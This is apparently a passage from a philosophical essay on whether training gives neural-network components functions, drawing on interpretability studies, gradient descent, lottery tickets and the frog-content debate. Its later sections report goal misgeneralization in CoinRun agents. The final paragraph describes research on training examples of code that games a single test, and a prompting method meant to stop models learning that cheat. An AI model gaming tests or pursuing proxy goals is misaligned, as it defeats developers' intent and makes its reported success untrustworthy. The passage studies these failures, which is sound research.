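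Some structures in a finished model may be vestigial, like the human tailbone. Early in training, language models behave somewhat like tables of which words tend to follow which, and they show more complex linguistic patterns only later, so a structure that was useful at first could remain after it stops being useful. Other structures may be side effects that never helped. Switching a part off does not reliably detect either kind, because it puts the model in an unfamiliar state, where it may behave erratically whether or not it normally relied on the part.

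Saphra proposes that researchers repeat their analyses on several checkpoints, the copies of the weights that developers save during training. In an example from her own work, her coauthors had found that text classifiers from different fine-tuning runs fell into clusters that generalised differently. But one cluster might have consisted of slower runs that would eventually have joined the other. Earlier checkpoints showed that models near the centre of a cluster became more strongly tied to it as training went on, although some other models moved to the better cluster.

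She concedes that simple claims, such as that a neuron is active when some property is present, need no history. She also says that causal claims require experiments and not just observation of training. A defender of causal roles can accept nearly all of this, because it treats history as evidence about what a part does now. Vestigial parts are harder to accommodate, because a vestigial part is one that had a function and lost it, and someone who has only the finished model can say only that the part does nothing.

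### Suppressing a structure during training

*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv, Saphra and colleagues, 2023) reports the experiment that comes closest to testing a selected-effects claim. Chen and colleagues trained versions of BERT, a language model that learns by filling in missing words. Some attention heads in a trained BERT specialise in grammatical relations. If "nests" is missing from "The bird builds ugly nests", one head may attend to "ugly" and another to "builds". Chen and colleagues call this syntactic attention structure. In ordinary training it appears abruptly, during a steep drop in the loss, and the model's grammar improves abruptly soon afterwards.

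A selected-effects theorist would say that these heads attend to grammatical neighbours because doing so helped to predict missing words. The timing fits this claim, but it would also fit a side effect of whatever else was changing. Moreover, when Chen and colleagues compared runs with different random starts, the runs with more of the structure were not better at grammar. So they intervened by adding a term to the loss:

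new loss = prediction loss + λ × attention between grammatically linked words.

Training penalises the structure when λ is positive and encourages it when λ is negative. The table gives the averages of three runs after 100,000 steps. GLUE is a set of language tasks for which the researchers fine-tuned each model. BLiMP measures how often a model prefers the grammatical sentence in a pair, so guessing would score 0.50.

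| Treatment of the structure | Prediction loss (lower is better) | GLUE | BLiMP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Suppression throughout training raised the loss and damaged the model's grammar. This is better evidence than removing heads from a finished model, because the suppressed model had 100,000 steps to develop a substitute and still did worse. However, the penalty applied to all attention between grammatically linked words, whatever the model used it for, and those words are often the most informative in the sentence. The model may have done worse because it had less access to them, and not specifically because it lacked heads that specialise in grammar.

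Encouraging more of the structure left the grammar score unchanged and made the loss much worse. Suppressing it briefly at the start gave a slightly lower loss than ordinary training, though the advantage faded in longer runs. Chen and colleagues conclude that the structure competes with another useful strategy, which seems to emerge at about 6,000 steps when the structure is absent. They suggest that ordinary models acquire the grammatical structure first because it is simple. The structure could still have a selected-effects function, since that doesn't require it to have been selected over the best alternative.

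The runs with temporary suppression are the most informative about why the structure arises. After a brief suppression, the structure appeared sooner and more strongly than usual, although by then only the prediction loss was acting on the weights. After a long suppression, the sudden rise never came. So the prediction loss favours the structure, but only in a model that has not already developed far in another direction. The experiment provides little evidence about why the structure persists. Testing that would require letting the structure form, removing it, and seeing whether ordinary training restored it.

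### Following components through training

Wang and colleagues and Chen and colleagues studied small models that were already a few years old. Olsson and colleagues also followed induction heads through training and saw them form after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, just as in-context learning suddenly improved. One-layer models, which normally cannot contain the two-step circuit, showed no such improvement until Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that a single layer could form induction heads.

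Researchers have since applied this approach to more kinds of components. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes attention heads as interchangeable at the start of training, though the "lottery ticket" hypothesis gives more weight to their random starting values. The survey also cites a 2025 result by Zucchet and colleagues that sparse attention, in which a head concentrates on a few tokens, depends on repetition in the training data. One would expect this if training keeps pattern-continuing heads because the data contain patterns to continue.

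Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, followed the components that make a verb agree with its subject, as in "The keys to the cabinet are". They used checkpoints of Pythia-1B and of ten runs of the smaller Pythia-410M with different random seeds. They measured a model's preference for the right verb by the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the right and wrong forms, averaged over test sentences. A component's necessity is the share of that preference that disappears when one replaces the component's activity with its average:

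necessity = (normal preference − preference after replacement) ÷ normal preference.

In the fully trained Pythia-1B, the preference is normally 3.48. Replacing the activity of 18 neurons and one attention head reduces it to 0.76, so 78% of the preference depends on this circuit.

All the models learned subject-verb agreement early. The median accuracy of the smaller models was 96.9% at step 2,000 of 143,000, and 91.7% at the end. Yet the parts responsible kept changing. In Pythia-1B, two heads in layer 15 at first carried the information about the subject to the verb. By step 18,000 a head in layer 13 had become the most important, and it remained so. None of the models had the same three leading heads at step 2,000 and at the end. The neurons changed less. Yao and colleagues found 21 neurons in Pythia-1B that were enough for half the effect at step 18,000, and 18 of these were still in the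 corresponding set at the end. As the leading head changed, most of the important neurons switched to the new route.

This does not fit well with a simple account in which training produces a part that does a job and then keeps it. Yao and colleagues suggest that the early, diffuse circuit may act as a scaffold for a more specialised one, but they say they have not explained the change. It is therefore unclear whether the head in layer 13 took over because it did the job better, as a selected-effects theorist would need to show, or because of some unrelated shift in the weights.

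The training record does help explain why the number of neurons in the circuit rose sharply again late in training in two of the smaller runs. The loss in those runs spiked at the same points. The spikes are probably the reason for the increase, and someone with only the finished weights would not know about them.

Dahiya and Blondin (2026) used the same sentences about Mary and John to test three Pythia models in *Copying Before Suppression*. Early in training, all three go through a phase of preferring the wrong name. At step 2,000, the model with 160 million weights chose correctly between the names only 32% of the time, even though its loss on ordinary text was falling. In this phase, a group of heads copies the repeated name to the output, and replacing these heads' outputs with averages shifted the model's preference toward the correct name.

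In the finished model, a different head attends to the second "John" and lowers that name's score. This head gave that position less than 1% of its attention at step 2,000 and 85% at step 3,000. When Dahiya and Blondin transplanted the head's final weights into the early model, accuracy rose to 69%. Across the three models, the transplant closed 35% to 68% of the gap in preference between the early and finished versions.

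Anyone who dissected the early model would have called the copying heads harmful, and for this task they were. But copying a recent name may well lower the loss on most text, in which case training could have favoured the activity that caused the errors. Dahiya and Blondin do not know why copying develops first. Suppression may become useful only when there is copying to suppress, or the order may come from the data. They say that deciding between these explanations would require changing the data or the training process. Comparing models could also narrow the possibilities. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) follows induction circuits in three models of similar size, chosen so that one pair differs in training text and another in architecture.

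*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) examines the point in training when an ability appears. When performance jumped between one checkpoint and the next, the experimenters took the attention patterns of certain heads from the later checkpoint and imposed them on the earlier one. This alone recovered the difference in performance. For a selected-effects theorist, this evidence is more useful than an analysis of the finished model because it shows what the new patterns contributed when they first appeared. It doesn't show that training kept them because of that contribution.

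These studies give little evidence that a component's origin predicts anything that dissection misses. Yao and colleagues and Dahiya and Blondin used training records to describe how circuits developed, but they did not test whether those records predict a finished model's behavior better than dissection alone. The closest to a positive result is a finding by Lovering and colleagues, which Saphra cites. They found that how easily a feature could be extracted from a model at the start, together with an analysis of the fine-tuning data, was more informative about the fine-tuned model's performance than examining the model at the end. This supports looking at earlier checkpoints, but it concerns what information a model starts with, not what training kept a component for.

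Pythia-1B allows a more direct test of the idea. The layer-15 head that used to contribute most runs after its replacement in layer 13, so it could compensate if someone removed that replacement. Its history suggests that it would do so more readily than other heads that contribute equally little in the finished model. Dissecting the intact model gives no reason to single it out. If the prediction held, it would also be more plausible that some of GPT-2's backup heads are former name movers.

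## Whether gradient descent is a form of selection

On a selected-effects theory, a part has a function only if it was selected for what it did. Natural selection and animal breeding clearly select parts in this way. It is less clear that gradient descent does, since the training program calculates a small correction to every weight and applies it. If this isn't selection, an attention head that helped lower the loss throughout training may still have no selected-effects function, even if the records of its training are complete.

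### Lewontin's conditions

The biologist Richard Lewontin proposed in 1970 a recipe for evolution by natural selection that many biologists and philosophers still use. Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, quotes its three conditions, which amount to these:

- variation: the individuals in a population differ from one another;
- differences in success: different variants survive and reproduce at different rates;
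- inheritance: offspring resemble their parents in how much they contribute to later generations.

The conditions don't require genes or living tissue, so a training run could in principle meet them. It easily meets the inheritance condition, because each version of the weights differs only slightly from the one before. But only one version exists at a time, so there is no variation among individuals. Versions also don't differ in reproductive success, because each has exactly one successor, whether its loss is high or low.

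This matters because some definitions of function include Lewontin's conditions. Rama (2025), in *Function and Selection Beyond Externalism*, quotes one by the philosopher Marc Artiga, under which a trait has the function F only if individuals whose trait did F reproduced more successfully than individuals without such a trait, and F contributed to their reproduction. Nothing inside a single training run satisfies this definition.

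### One weight, two procedures

A model with one weight shows how gradient descent differs from a procedure that clearly selects. Suppose the loss is (1 − *w*)², which is lowest at *w* = 1, and *w* starts at 0.2, where the loss is 0.64. The gradient there is −2 × (1 − 0.2) = −1.6. With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent moves the weight to 0.2 + 0.16 = 0.36, and the loss falls to about 0.41.

A second program makes five copies of the model, adds a random number to the weight in each, and measures the results.

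| Weight in the copy | Loss |
| --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 0.90 |
| 0.14 | 0.74 |
| 0.23 | 0.59 |
| 0.31 | 0.48 |
| 0.38 | 0.38 |

It keeps the last copy, deletes the others, and makes five new copies of the winner for the next round.

The two programs make almost the same progress, but they find the new value differently. The second program tries 0.38 and keeps it because it does better than four other values. Gradient descent calculates its move to 0.36 from the slope of the loss at 0.2, without first measuring the loss at 0.36 or creating other copies to compare.

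The difference is clearest when a step increases the loss. With a step size of 1.2, the same gradient would take the weight to 2.12, where the loss is 1.25, nearly twice what it was. Gradient descent would still take this step, because the basic procedure doesn't check the result. A program that keeps the best of the parent and its copies can never end a round with a higher loss than it started with.

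This is awkward for a selected-effects theory, which explains why a thing is there by the past effects of such things. The weight was set to 0.36 because a small increase from 0.2 *would* lower the loss, not because of any effect it had already had at 0.36. But the size of the correction depends on the weight's effect at 0.2, where it made the output too low, and the next correction will depend on its effect at 0.36. Over thousands of steps, a component's actual effects on the model's outputs help determine its weights, even though the program never tries out alternatives.

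### When mutation and selection match gradient descent

Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, derived a precise connection between the two kinds of procedure. In their version of mutation and selection, the program adds an independent random number to every weight and measures the loss. If the loss hasn't risen, it keeps the change. If the loss has risen, it keeps the change with probability

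e^(−β × rise in loss),

and otherwise goes back to the old weights. The number β sets how strict the program is. When the mutations are very small, the weights follow gradient descent plus random noise, with a step size of βσ²/2, where σ is the typical size of a mutation. In an average over many independent runs from the same starting weights, the noise cancels and only gradient descent is left.

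In the one-weight model with σ = 0.01 and β = 10, the program always accepts a mutation from 0.2 to 0.21 and accepts one from 0.2 to 0.19 about 85% of the time. Because of this slight bias, the average weight after 200 rounds is about 0.345, the same as after 200 steps of gradient descent at the matching step size of 0.0005. But a single run typically ends about 0.13 from that average, which is nearly as far as the average itself moved (0.145), so many individual runs look nothing like gradient descent.

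The result requires a loss that depends only on the weights, whereas developers of large models usually measure the loss on a new random batch of data at each step. The match is exact only as the size of the mutations approaches zero. With larger mutations the network can still learn, but it follows a different path, and with very large ones it doesn't learn in any practical amount of time. If the program accepts only mutations that don't raise the loss, it matches a variant of gradient descent in which the length of a step doesn't depend on how steep the slope is.

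Whitelam and colleagues tested this strict rule on a network with 90 weights that learned to reproduce a sine curve. The average of 1,000 mutating runs stayed close to the gradient-descent run, apart from some discrepancy in the largest weights. The average of 100 runs also stayed close to gradient descent for a network with eight hidden layers and 7,489 parameters.

None of this makes gradient descent a form of selection. Someone could estimate the area of a pond by throwing stones at random over a field and counting the splashes, or by surveying the pond and calculating its area. The answers would agree, but the surveyor would not have thrown any stones. Similarly, gradient descent produces a model without trying and rejecting mutations.

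The result challenges anyone who thinks the difference is important for functions. If an edge detector that arose by mutation and selection has a function, it is hard to see why an almost identical one should lack it just because the program calculated the improvements. Reducing errors shaped the weights of both detectors, so anyone who thinks functions depend on history has to say which feature of that history confers them.

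### One model instead of a population

Whitelam and colleagues point out that the mutating program needs only one network at a time. Arthur argues more generally that selection doesn't need a population. He adapts an example from Richard Dawkins, in which someone looks for a particular phrase by randomly spinning a lock's 23 lettered wheels. Getting all the letters right at once would take about 10²⁵ years at one try per second. If each wheel stays in place once it shows the right letter, the search takes about ten minutes, even though there is only one lock and it doesn't reproduce.

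According to Arthur, cumulative selection occurs when a system's features vary randomly over time, some states last longer than others, and the system has memory, meaning that a state lasts about as long as recent states did. He shows that Lewontin's recipe is the special case in which the system is a population of reproducing individuals.

Elliott Sober and other philosophers have held that selection requires a population by definition. Arthur replies that the word requires only options, as when someone selects a dish from a single copy of a menu. That seems right about the word, but both the menu and the lock involve rivals. The menu lists dishes that the diner turns down, and the lock shows wrong letters one after another before the right ones replace them. Gradient descent moves the weight from 0.2 to 0.36 without trying any other new value, so the lack of trials is a bigger obstacle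 to calling it selection than the lack of a population.

### Weights that change instead of surviving

It is hard to say what training has kept, because most weights in a model change a little at every step, whereas a correct letter on the lock stays where it is.

Arthur avoids this problem by defining persistence as the time a feature takes to change by a set amount. In the one-weight example, a weight of 0.2 moves by 0.16, but a weight of 0.9 would move by only 0.02. Values near the best one therefore last longer, so he counts stochastic gradient descent, the standard form that uses random batches of data, as cumulative selection.

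Yet weights also persist when they do nothing. Suppose a unit outputs zero on every training example, and small changes to its incoming weights wouldn't change that. The gradients for those weights are then also zero, so unless the program shrinks idle weights, they will keep their values longer than any useful weight. Arthur defines an adaptation as a feature value that makes a state more persistent, which would make the idle weights very well adapted. A theory of functions that relies on persistence must also explain why the weights persisted.

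A more promising claim is that training keeps patterns, such as a unit's response to edges, which can persist while all the unit's weights drift. If responding to edges lowers the loss, a disturbance that weakens the response will usually produce a gradient that strengthens it again. Training doesn't correct a slight change to an idle unit's weights in this way. Both units may last until the end of training, but only the edge detector is maintained by its effects.

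### Changes in a chosen direction

Goldstein and Levinstein admit that training, unlike mutation, makes its changes in a chosen direction. They reply that training and natural selection both have a goal, but the same is true of a carpenter planing a door until it fits its frame, and nobody would say that the door evolved. The carpenter's work has a goal because the carpenter intends it. If training also gets its goal from people's intentions, then the evolutionary view bases a model's purpose on what people want.

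As Rama explains, biological mutations are random in the sense that they don't arise because of what they would do for the organism. This is true even though some stretches of DNA mutate more often than others. Gradient steps do arise because of how they would change the loss, so they are not random in this sense.

Rama thinks that variation in organisms is also directed, and more often than standard evolutionary theory recognises. His examples include a plant, *Polygonum cespitosum*, that changed its form, physiology and reproduction in response to new conditions when it invaded North America. The new variants spread quickly. If the plant's own development adjusted it to those conditions, the useful variants didn't arise blindly and then get sorted by selection. He proposes that function helps to cause selection, and he criticises Garson for denying that a new trait can have a function before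 selection has acted on it. But he admits that nobody has worked out a full theory of this kind, and he reports the criticisms of the standard view without defending them.

If Rama is right, directed variation is compatible with having a function. That helps someone who argues that training gives models functions, but it doesn't make gradient descent a form of selection. When directed variation explains more of an organism's fit to its surroundings, selection explains less. In basic gradient descent, selection explains nothing, because the program never rejects a step.

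Arthur accepts that the gradient biases the changes and compares training to selective breeding, in which people control how the offspring vary. But breeders still have to see how the offspring turn out before they choose among them. His account also has the odd consequence that the edge detector's function depends on whether the program picks its data at random. Stochastic gradient descent is random because it uses a random choice of data for each step. If the program used all the data every time, nothing would be random after the start, and training would not meet his condition on variation. Arthur is cautious about the case and says he includes it mostly "to stimulate ideas".

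Reinforcement learning comes closer to selection because it involves trials. Suppose a language model produces eight answers to a mathematics problem, two of them correct, and the program makes answers like those two more probable. The model actually produced the six wrong answers, and the scorer marked them down. Ways of answering vary, succeed at different rates and become more or less common in later rounds, which is quite close to what Lewontin described. The program still calculates the changes to the weights, but it bases them on the results of the model's attempts. A habit that a chatbot acquired this way is therefore more plausibly a product of selection than one it acquired in pretraining.

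### Random starts and lottery tickets

The initial weights are random in the biologist's sense, because the program picks them without regard to the loss. Erden (2025), in *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI*, suggests that they form a large pool of variation on which gradient descent acts as a selective force, amplifying weights that reduce error and diminishing the others. Erden adds that this happens only once, because training cannot generate new variation on top of what it has built without disrupting it.

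Arthur and Erden both treat gradient descent as selective, but Arthur finds new variation in every step, whereas Erden finds all of it at the start. Arthur gives a series of ever finer sieves, which sorts gravel but produces no new kinds of stone, as an example of a process that is *not* cumulative selection. In Erden's account, training is rather like those sieves, except that it also alters what it sorts.

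The best-known experiment on random starting weights is in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2018), by Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin. They trained a network, removed the smallest weights, and reset the rest to their original random values. Then they trained the smaller network and repeated the cycle, removing about a fifth of the remaining weights each time. One network, which recognised handwritten digits, began with about 266,000 weights. It learned faster than the full network and was more accurate on new digits with 21% of its weights left, and did about as well with 3.6% left.

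The starting values seemed to matter. When Frankle and Carbin gave the remaining weights new random values, the small networks learned more slowly, and their accuracy began to fall when around 21% of the weights were left. They proposed that a large random network contains small subnetworks, or "winning tickets", whose starting values happen to make them easy to train.

Later work weakened the claim about starting values. In *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning* (2018), Liu and colleagues reported that with a larger step size, the original values had no advantage over new random ones in the image networks they tested. Frankle, Carbin and colleagues then found that the method could work in larger networks if they reset the remaining weights to their values from between 0.1% and 7% of the way through training. In those networks, the early steps of gradient descent helped to make the winning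 ticket, so the random starting values did not already contain it.

In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (2019), Zhou and colleagues found that whether a weight started out positive or negative mattered more than its exact size. They could also make an untrained network recognise most handwritten digits just by removing some of its weights. This is selection in the plain sense, since they kept some random weights, discarded others and changed none. But they used the results of training to decide which weights to remove, so the selection depended heavily on gradient descent.

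Even in the original lottery ticket experiment, the researchers removed the losing weights themselves. In ordinary training, those weights stay in the model. And since a winning ticket learns well when trained alone, its success in the experiment doesn't show that it had to outcompete other parts of the network.

### Whether parts of a model compete

Garson's theory requires competition within a population, as among the synapses in a kitten's visual cortex. A small calculation shows how something similar can happen between parts of a model. Suppose a model has two paths from input to output, each with two weights in a row. When the input is 1, each path contributes the product of its weights, and the model adds the contributions. The correct output is 1. Both weights on the strong path start at 0.4, so it contributes 0.16, while both weights on the weak path start at 0.1, so it contributes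 0.01.

The gradient for each weight is proportional to the remaining error times the other weight on its path, so each step multiplies all four weights by the same factor. With a step size of 0.1, the first step raises the strong path's weights to about 0.47 and the weak path's to about 0.12. When the output reaches 1, the strong path contributes about 0.94 and the weak path about 0.06. By itself, the weak path would have kept growing until it contributed 1, but it stopped because the strong path had removed most of the error that would have driven its growth.

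This is competition for a limited resource, as when one plant stunts another by taking the light. But the weak path remains, and its weights have more than doubled. Whether it disappears depends on details of the training. If the program also moves every weight towards zero by a small fixed amount at each step, the strong path settles where the remaining error just balances this shrinkage. That error is too small to sustain the weak path, which shrinks to nothing. Developers more often shrink weights in proportion to their size, which in this example leaves the ratio between the paths unchanged, so both survive.

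Garson's theory thus plausibly covers the fixed-amount case, in which one path outlasts another because it reduces the error. In the other cases, a defender would have to stretch the theory by counting more of what training does as a kind of survival. Either way, single weights are poor candidates for competitors, because the two weights on a path help each other grow.

Researchers could look for this sort of competition in real models. In Pythia-1B, for example, a head in layer 13 replaced two heads in layer 15 as the most important for subject-verb agreement. Researchers could restart training from an early checkpoint with the layer-13 head disabled. If the layer-15 heads then remained important for agreement, competition probably displaced them in the original run. If their importance declined anyway, something else caused the change.

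### Functions without selection

In its basic form, gradient descent doesn't meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, and it improves a model without trying alternatives. But it does shape a model's components by their effects, which is enough for some versions of the evolutionary view of function but not for others.

Under definitions that require reproduction, such as Artiga's, a single training run can't give components functions. Components can acquire them only once people copy finished models and choose among them. Garson's theory can apply earlier, but only to components that had rivals, and showing this requires evidence about the particular run. Whether gradient descent is selection matters least for the theory that Butlin takes from Shea, which counts learning from feedback as a source of functions in its own right, even when the program calculates improvements rather than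 finding them by trial.

Without selection, though, it is harder to explain why shaping a thing according to its effects should give it functions. A pebble in a stream becomes smooth because the parts that stick out wear away fastest. Its shape results from the effects of its earlier shapes, but its smoothness has no function. Shea can exclude the pebble, as he excludes the gas leak, because erosion isn't on his list of processes that confer functions. But someone who doubts the list will want to know how training differs from erosion.

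Training corrects errors, whereas a pebble wearing down has no errors to correct. But the loss determines what counts as an error in training, and engineers wrote the loss. Millikan's theory can accept this, since it already derives the components' functions from that of the training program. This version of the theory doesn't need gradient descent to be selection, and it explains why the pebble has no function.

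## What a model was selected for

Even if training gives components functions, through selection or otherwise, it may not determine what those functions are. Training changes a component because of its effects on the examples in the data. Two descriptions of those effects can fit every training example equally well but imply different effects on a new one. Philosophers have argued about this problem since the 1980s, usually using a frog as the example.

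### The frog and the fly

A leopard frog shoots out its tongue at anything small and dark that moves past at the right distance and speed. It can't tell a fly from a pellet, but where frogs evolved, enough of these objects were flies to keep frogs fed. *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction* (Artiga, 2011) describes this case, assuming for simplicity that frogs eat only flies. A state of the frog's visual system triggers the tongue strike, and frogs have that state because of what it did for their ancestors. The state's function could be to detect flies, to detect food, or to detect small, dark, moving things.

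Jerry Fodor argued in 1990 that natural selection can't settle whether the state that makes a frog snap means "fly" or "small, dark, moving thing". If the small, dark, moving things around ancestral frogs were flies, snapping at such things was the same as snapping at flies and helped the frogs equally. The choice matters because it determines what counts as a mistake. A frog that snaps at a pellet is in error if the state means "fly", but not if it means "small, dark, moving thing".

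The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* sets out the main answers to what the frog's state means. Millikan starts with the system that uses the state, here the one that catches prey. Frogs still have this system because snapping sometimes fed their ancestors. It fed them only when there was food in front of them, so on Millikan's account the state means that there is food, and a frog that swallows a pellet is mistaken. One objection is that this method gives contents that are far too specific. An infected fly would not have helped an ancestral frog, and neither would a healthy fly with a crow standing beside it, so the state might mean "uninfected food with no crow nearby".

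Neander starts with the visual system that produces the state. Selection can favour a system only for sensitivities it has, and a frog's visual system isn't sensitive to nutrition. Two specks that look alike affect it in the same way, even if only one is edible. It responds to size, darkness and movement, so on her theory the state is about small, dark, moving things. The frog with the pellet has therefore seen correctly, even though the pellet isn't food. Frogs can still make mistakes, as when one with brain damage tries to catch an experimenter's hand.

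The kimu, an imaginary animal that Pietroski invented in 1992, illustrates the disagreement. Kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that red things cause. These kimu enjoy the sensation, so they climb the nearest hill every morning to see the sunrise. This happens to take them out of the valley at dawn, when predators called snorf hunt there, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. On Millikan's theory the state means something like "fewer snorf this way", and she accepts this. Pietroski thinks it plainly means red, and says the kimu would eagerly join a crowd of snorf if someone planted a red flag among them. On Neander's theory it also means red.

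### Selection of and selection for

The usual reply to Fodor relies on a distinction that Elliott Sober drew in 1984. He illustrated it with a child's toy, a cylinder divided into three levels by two perforated layers. The holes in the upper layer are larger than those in the lower one. A child puts in small red balls, medium blue balls and large yellow balls, and shakes the toy until all the red ones are at the bottom. The balls at the bottom are both red and small, so there has been selection *of* red balls and selection *of* small balls. But there has been selection *for* smallness only, because they got through the holes by being small.

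Sober (2008), in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, distinguishes selection of a trait from selection for it in organisms. There is selection of a trait if individuals with it have a higher average fitness than individuals without it, and selection for the trait if having it *causes* individuals to survive and reproduce better. A selected-effects theory can use this distinction to separate the heart's pumping from its thumping, although the two always occur together.

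Fodor accepts that the structure of the toy determines what it selects for. Sober asks why mechanisms in nature couldn't do the same for organisms. Biologists can seldom rerun evolution with two features separated, but the mechanism behind a trained model is a program, and its developers can run it again on different data.

The distinction does not settle the case of the frog, because the size and darkness of the specks and their food value all helped frogs to survive, whereas thumping did nothing for ancestral animals. Frogs got fed by snapping at small, dark, moving things. Neander describes a longer chain of the same kind. A gene changes the shape of an antelope's haemoglobin, so its blood takes up more oxygen. The antelope can then move to higher ground, where richer pasture keeps it in better health. Every link helped the gene to spread. On a selected-effects theory, the whole chain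 is the function, so people who name different links don't contradict each other.

Many philosophers have tried to single out one link by asking what would have happened if the features had not occurred together. Frogs would have evolved to snap at red triangles if flies had looked like that, but they would not have evolved to snap at black specks if the specks had been pellets, so the detector seems to be for flies. Artiga reports that Goode and Griffiths reply by extending this reasoning to an absurd conclusion. If flies had not improved the frog's fitness, frogs would have evolved to catch something else that did, so by this reasoning the detector is for fitness-enhancing things, as is every other detector in nature.

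By the same reasoning, every component of a trained model would be for lowering the loss. That may be true, but it doesn't distinguish an edge detector from a head that matches brackets. Artiga thinks that both the original argument and Goode and Griffiths's criticism of it misuse Sober's distinction. Whoever is right, asking what would have happened leads too far along the causal chain unless we have a rule for where to stop.

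### Two cues that always agree

The competing descriptions of the frog's detector lie on one causal chain, but a model can also use two cues in parallel. Suppose its output is *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, where *x*₁ stands for an object's shape and *x*₂ for its colour. Each cue and the label is either +1 or −1. In training, both cues always equal the label. The loss is the squared error.

On every training example, the error depends only on the sum of the two weights, so the gradient is the same for both. Each step therefore changes both weights equally, until they add up to 1. The table shows two runs that differ only in their random starting weights. In the last column, the label and the first cue are +1, and the second cue has flipped to −1.

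| Starting weights | Weights after training | Output when the second cue flips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (0.1, 0.5) | (0.3, 0.7) | 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 |
| (0.5, 0.1) | (0.7, 0.3) | 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4 |

Both models fit the training data perfectly. If we take the sign of the output as the answer, the first model gets the new case wrong and the second gets it right.

The output on the new case is *w*₁ − *w*₂. Training adds equal amounts to the two weights, so it never changes this difference, and the first model would already have given −0.4 on this case before training began. How it resolves the conflict therefore depends entirely on random initialisation. Training raised both weights by 0.2 in both runs because each cue reduced the error equally well. An evolutionary account based only on what training favoured has to assign the two models the same function, although they give opposite answers when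 the cues conflict.

A few training examples in which the cues conflict would change this. Suppose the second cue flips in 2% of the examples and the label follows the first. Only the weights (1, 0) then bring the loss to zero, so training leads to them from any starting point. If every step uses the average loss over all the examples and a step size of 0.1, the first model is within 0.01 of the right output on ordinary examples after 8 steps, but it takes 42 steps to get the right sign on the conflicting ones.

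A model can also come to rely mainly on the stronger cue without any conflicting examples. Suppose again that the cues always agree, but the second is now +3 or −3. Its weight receives three times the gradient, so a model that starts with both weights at zero ends at (0.1, 0.3). The second cue supplies 0.9 of the output of 1, and flipping it changes the output to −0.8. Any start close to zero gives nearly the same result. It seems fair to say that training selected mainly for tracking the second cue, since changes to its weight produced most of the drop in loss.

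### CoinRun

Experiments on larger systems have tended to resemble the version with one strong cue. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points and is the only source of points. In training it was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers placed it randomly, the agents still handled the obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This happened with several random seeds, so chance in the starting weights doesn't explain it.

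Researchers call the result goal misgeneralization, because the agent is still capable but seems to pursue something other than the reward. This can be hard to detect from the score alone, since an agent that ignores the coin will often run into it anyway. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. A baseline agent collected it in 55.50%, and the difference may come only from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

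Moving right and reaching the wall also coincide in training, so Langosco and colleagues separated them by making the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept moving right through it every time. The system also contains a critic, which estimates future reward and helps train the part that chooses the moves. The critic's estimates were highest beside the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. One training run with one reward therefore gave two parts of the system different dispositions, and neither was to seek the coin.

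Another of their experiments resembles the two-cue model. An agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, not counting those in which the red line blocked the way. Nothing in the reward favoured colour over shape. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the preference came from inductive biases, the tendencies of an architecture and a training procedure to produce some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. They expect an agent to learn a substitute for the reward when the substitute depends on simpler features than the reward does or comes up more often.

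In a third game, agents earned points only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so collecting keys was a good way to earn points. When the researchers reversed the proportions, agents went out of their way to pick up every key before opening the last chest, though half the keys were useless. In this game the substitute, collecting keys, helped cause the reward, like the antelope's extra oxygen, and training selected for it.

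Moving right in CoinRun was likewise rewarded because it led to the coin. On Millikan's view, the states that drive the agent to the right are therefore about where the coin is. On Neander's view, they are about whatever features of the screen the agent responds to, which do not seem to include the coin. The agent keeps moving right when this no longer leads to the coin, as a kimu would keep climbing its hill after the snorf had moved there.

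Researchers could test whether the sight of the coin affected what training favoured by training agents on levels where the coin is invisible but still earns 10 points. If these agents learned just as quickly and behaved the same way afterwards, the coin's appearance had made no difference. It would have been present at every success without contributing to any, like the colour of the small balls in Sober's toy.

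More varied training separates the candidates, as in the two-cue model. Placing the coin at random in only 2% of training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which agents learned to find coins anywhere after training with coins spread over just the rightmost fifth of each level. Agents can still rely on an imperfect substitute, though. In a maze game where the goal was at first always in the top right corner, Langosco and colleagues let it appear in a gradually larger region around that corner, and agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. Information other than reward may also help. *CoinRun* describes a different algorithm, ACE, that kept learning in the levels with moved coins without reward information. Its agent would turn back for a coin where the standard agent stayed stuck.

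### Changing the instruction

The request in a language model's prompt is also a cue, and developers can edit it without changing the behaviour they train. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers and colleagues (2025) start with training examples of unwanted behaviour, such as programs that pass the one test provided and fail on all other inputs. They keep the programs but add an instruction to each request, asking for code that works only on the provided test. Nobody adds the instruction when using the finished model. Wichers and colleagues hypothesise that including it during training prevents the model from learning to cheat when nobody has asked it to. As a check, they also tried adding instructions unrelated to cheating.

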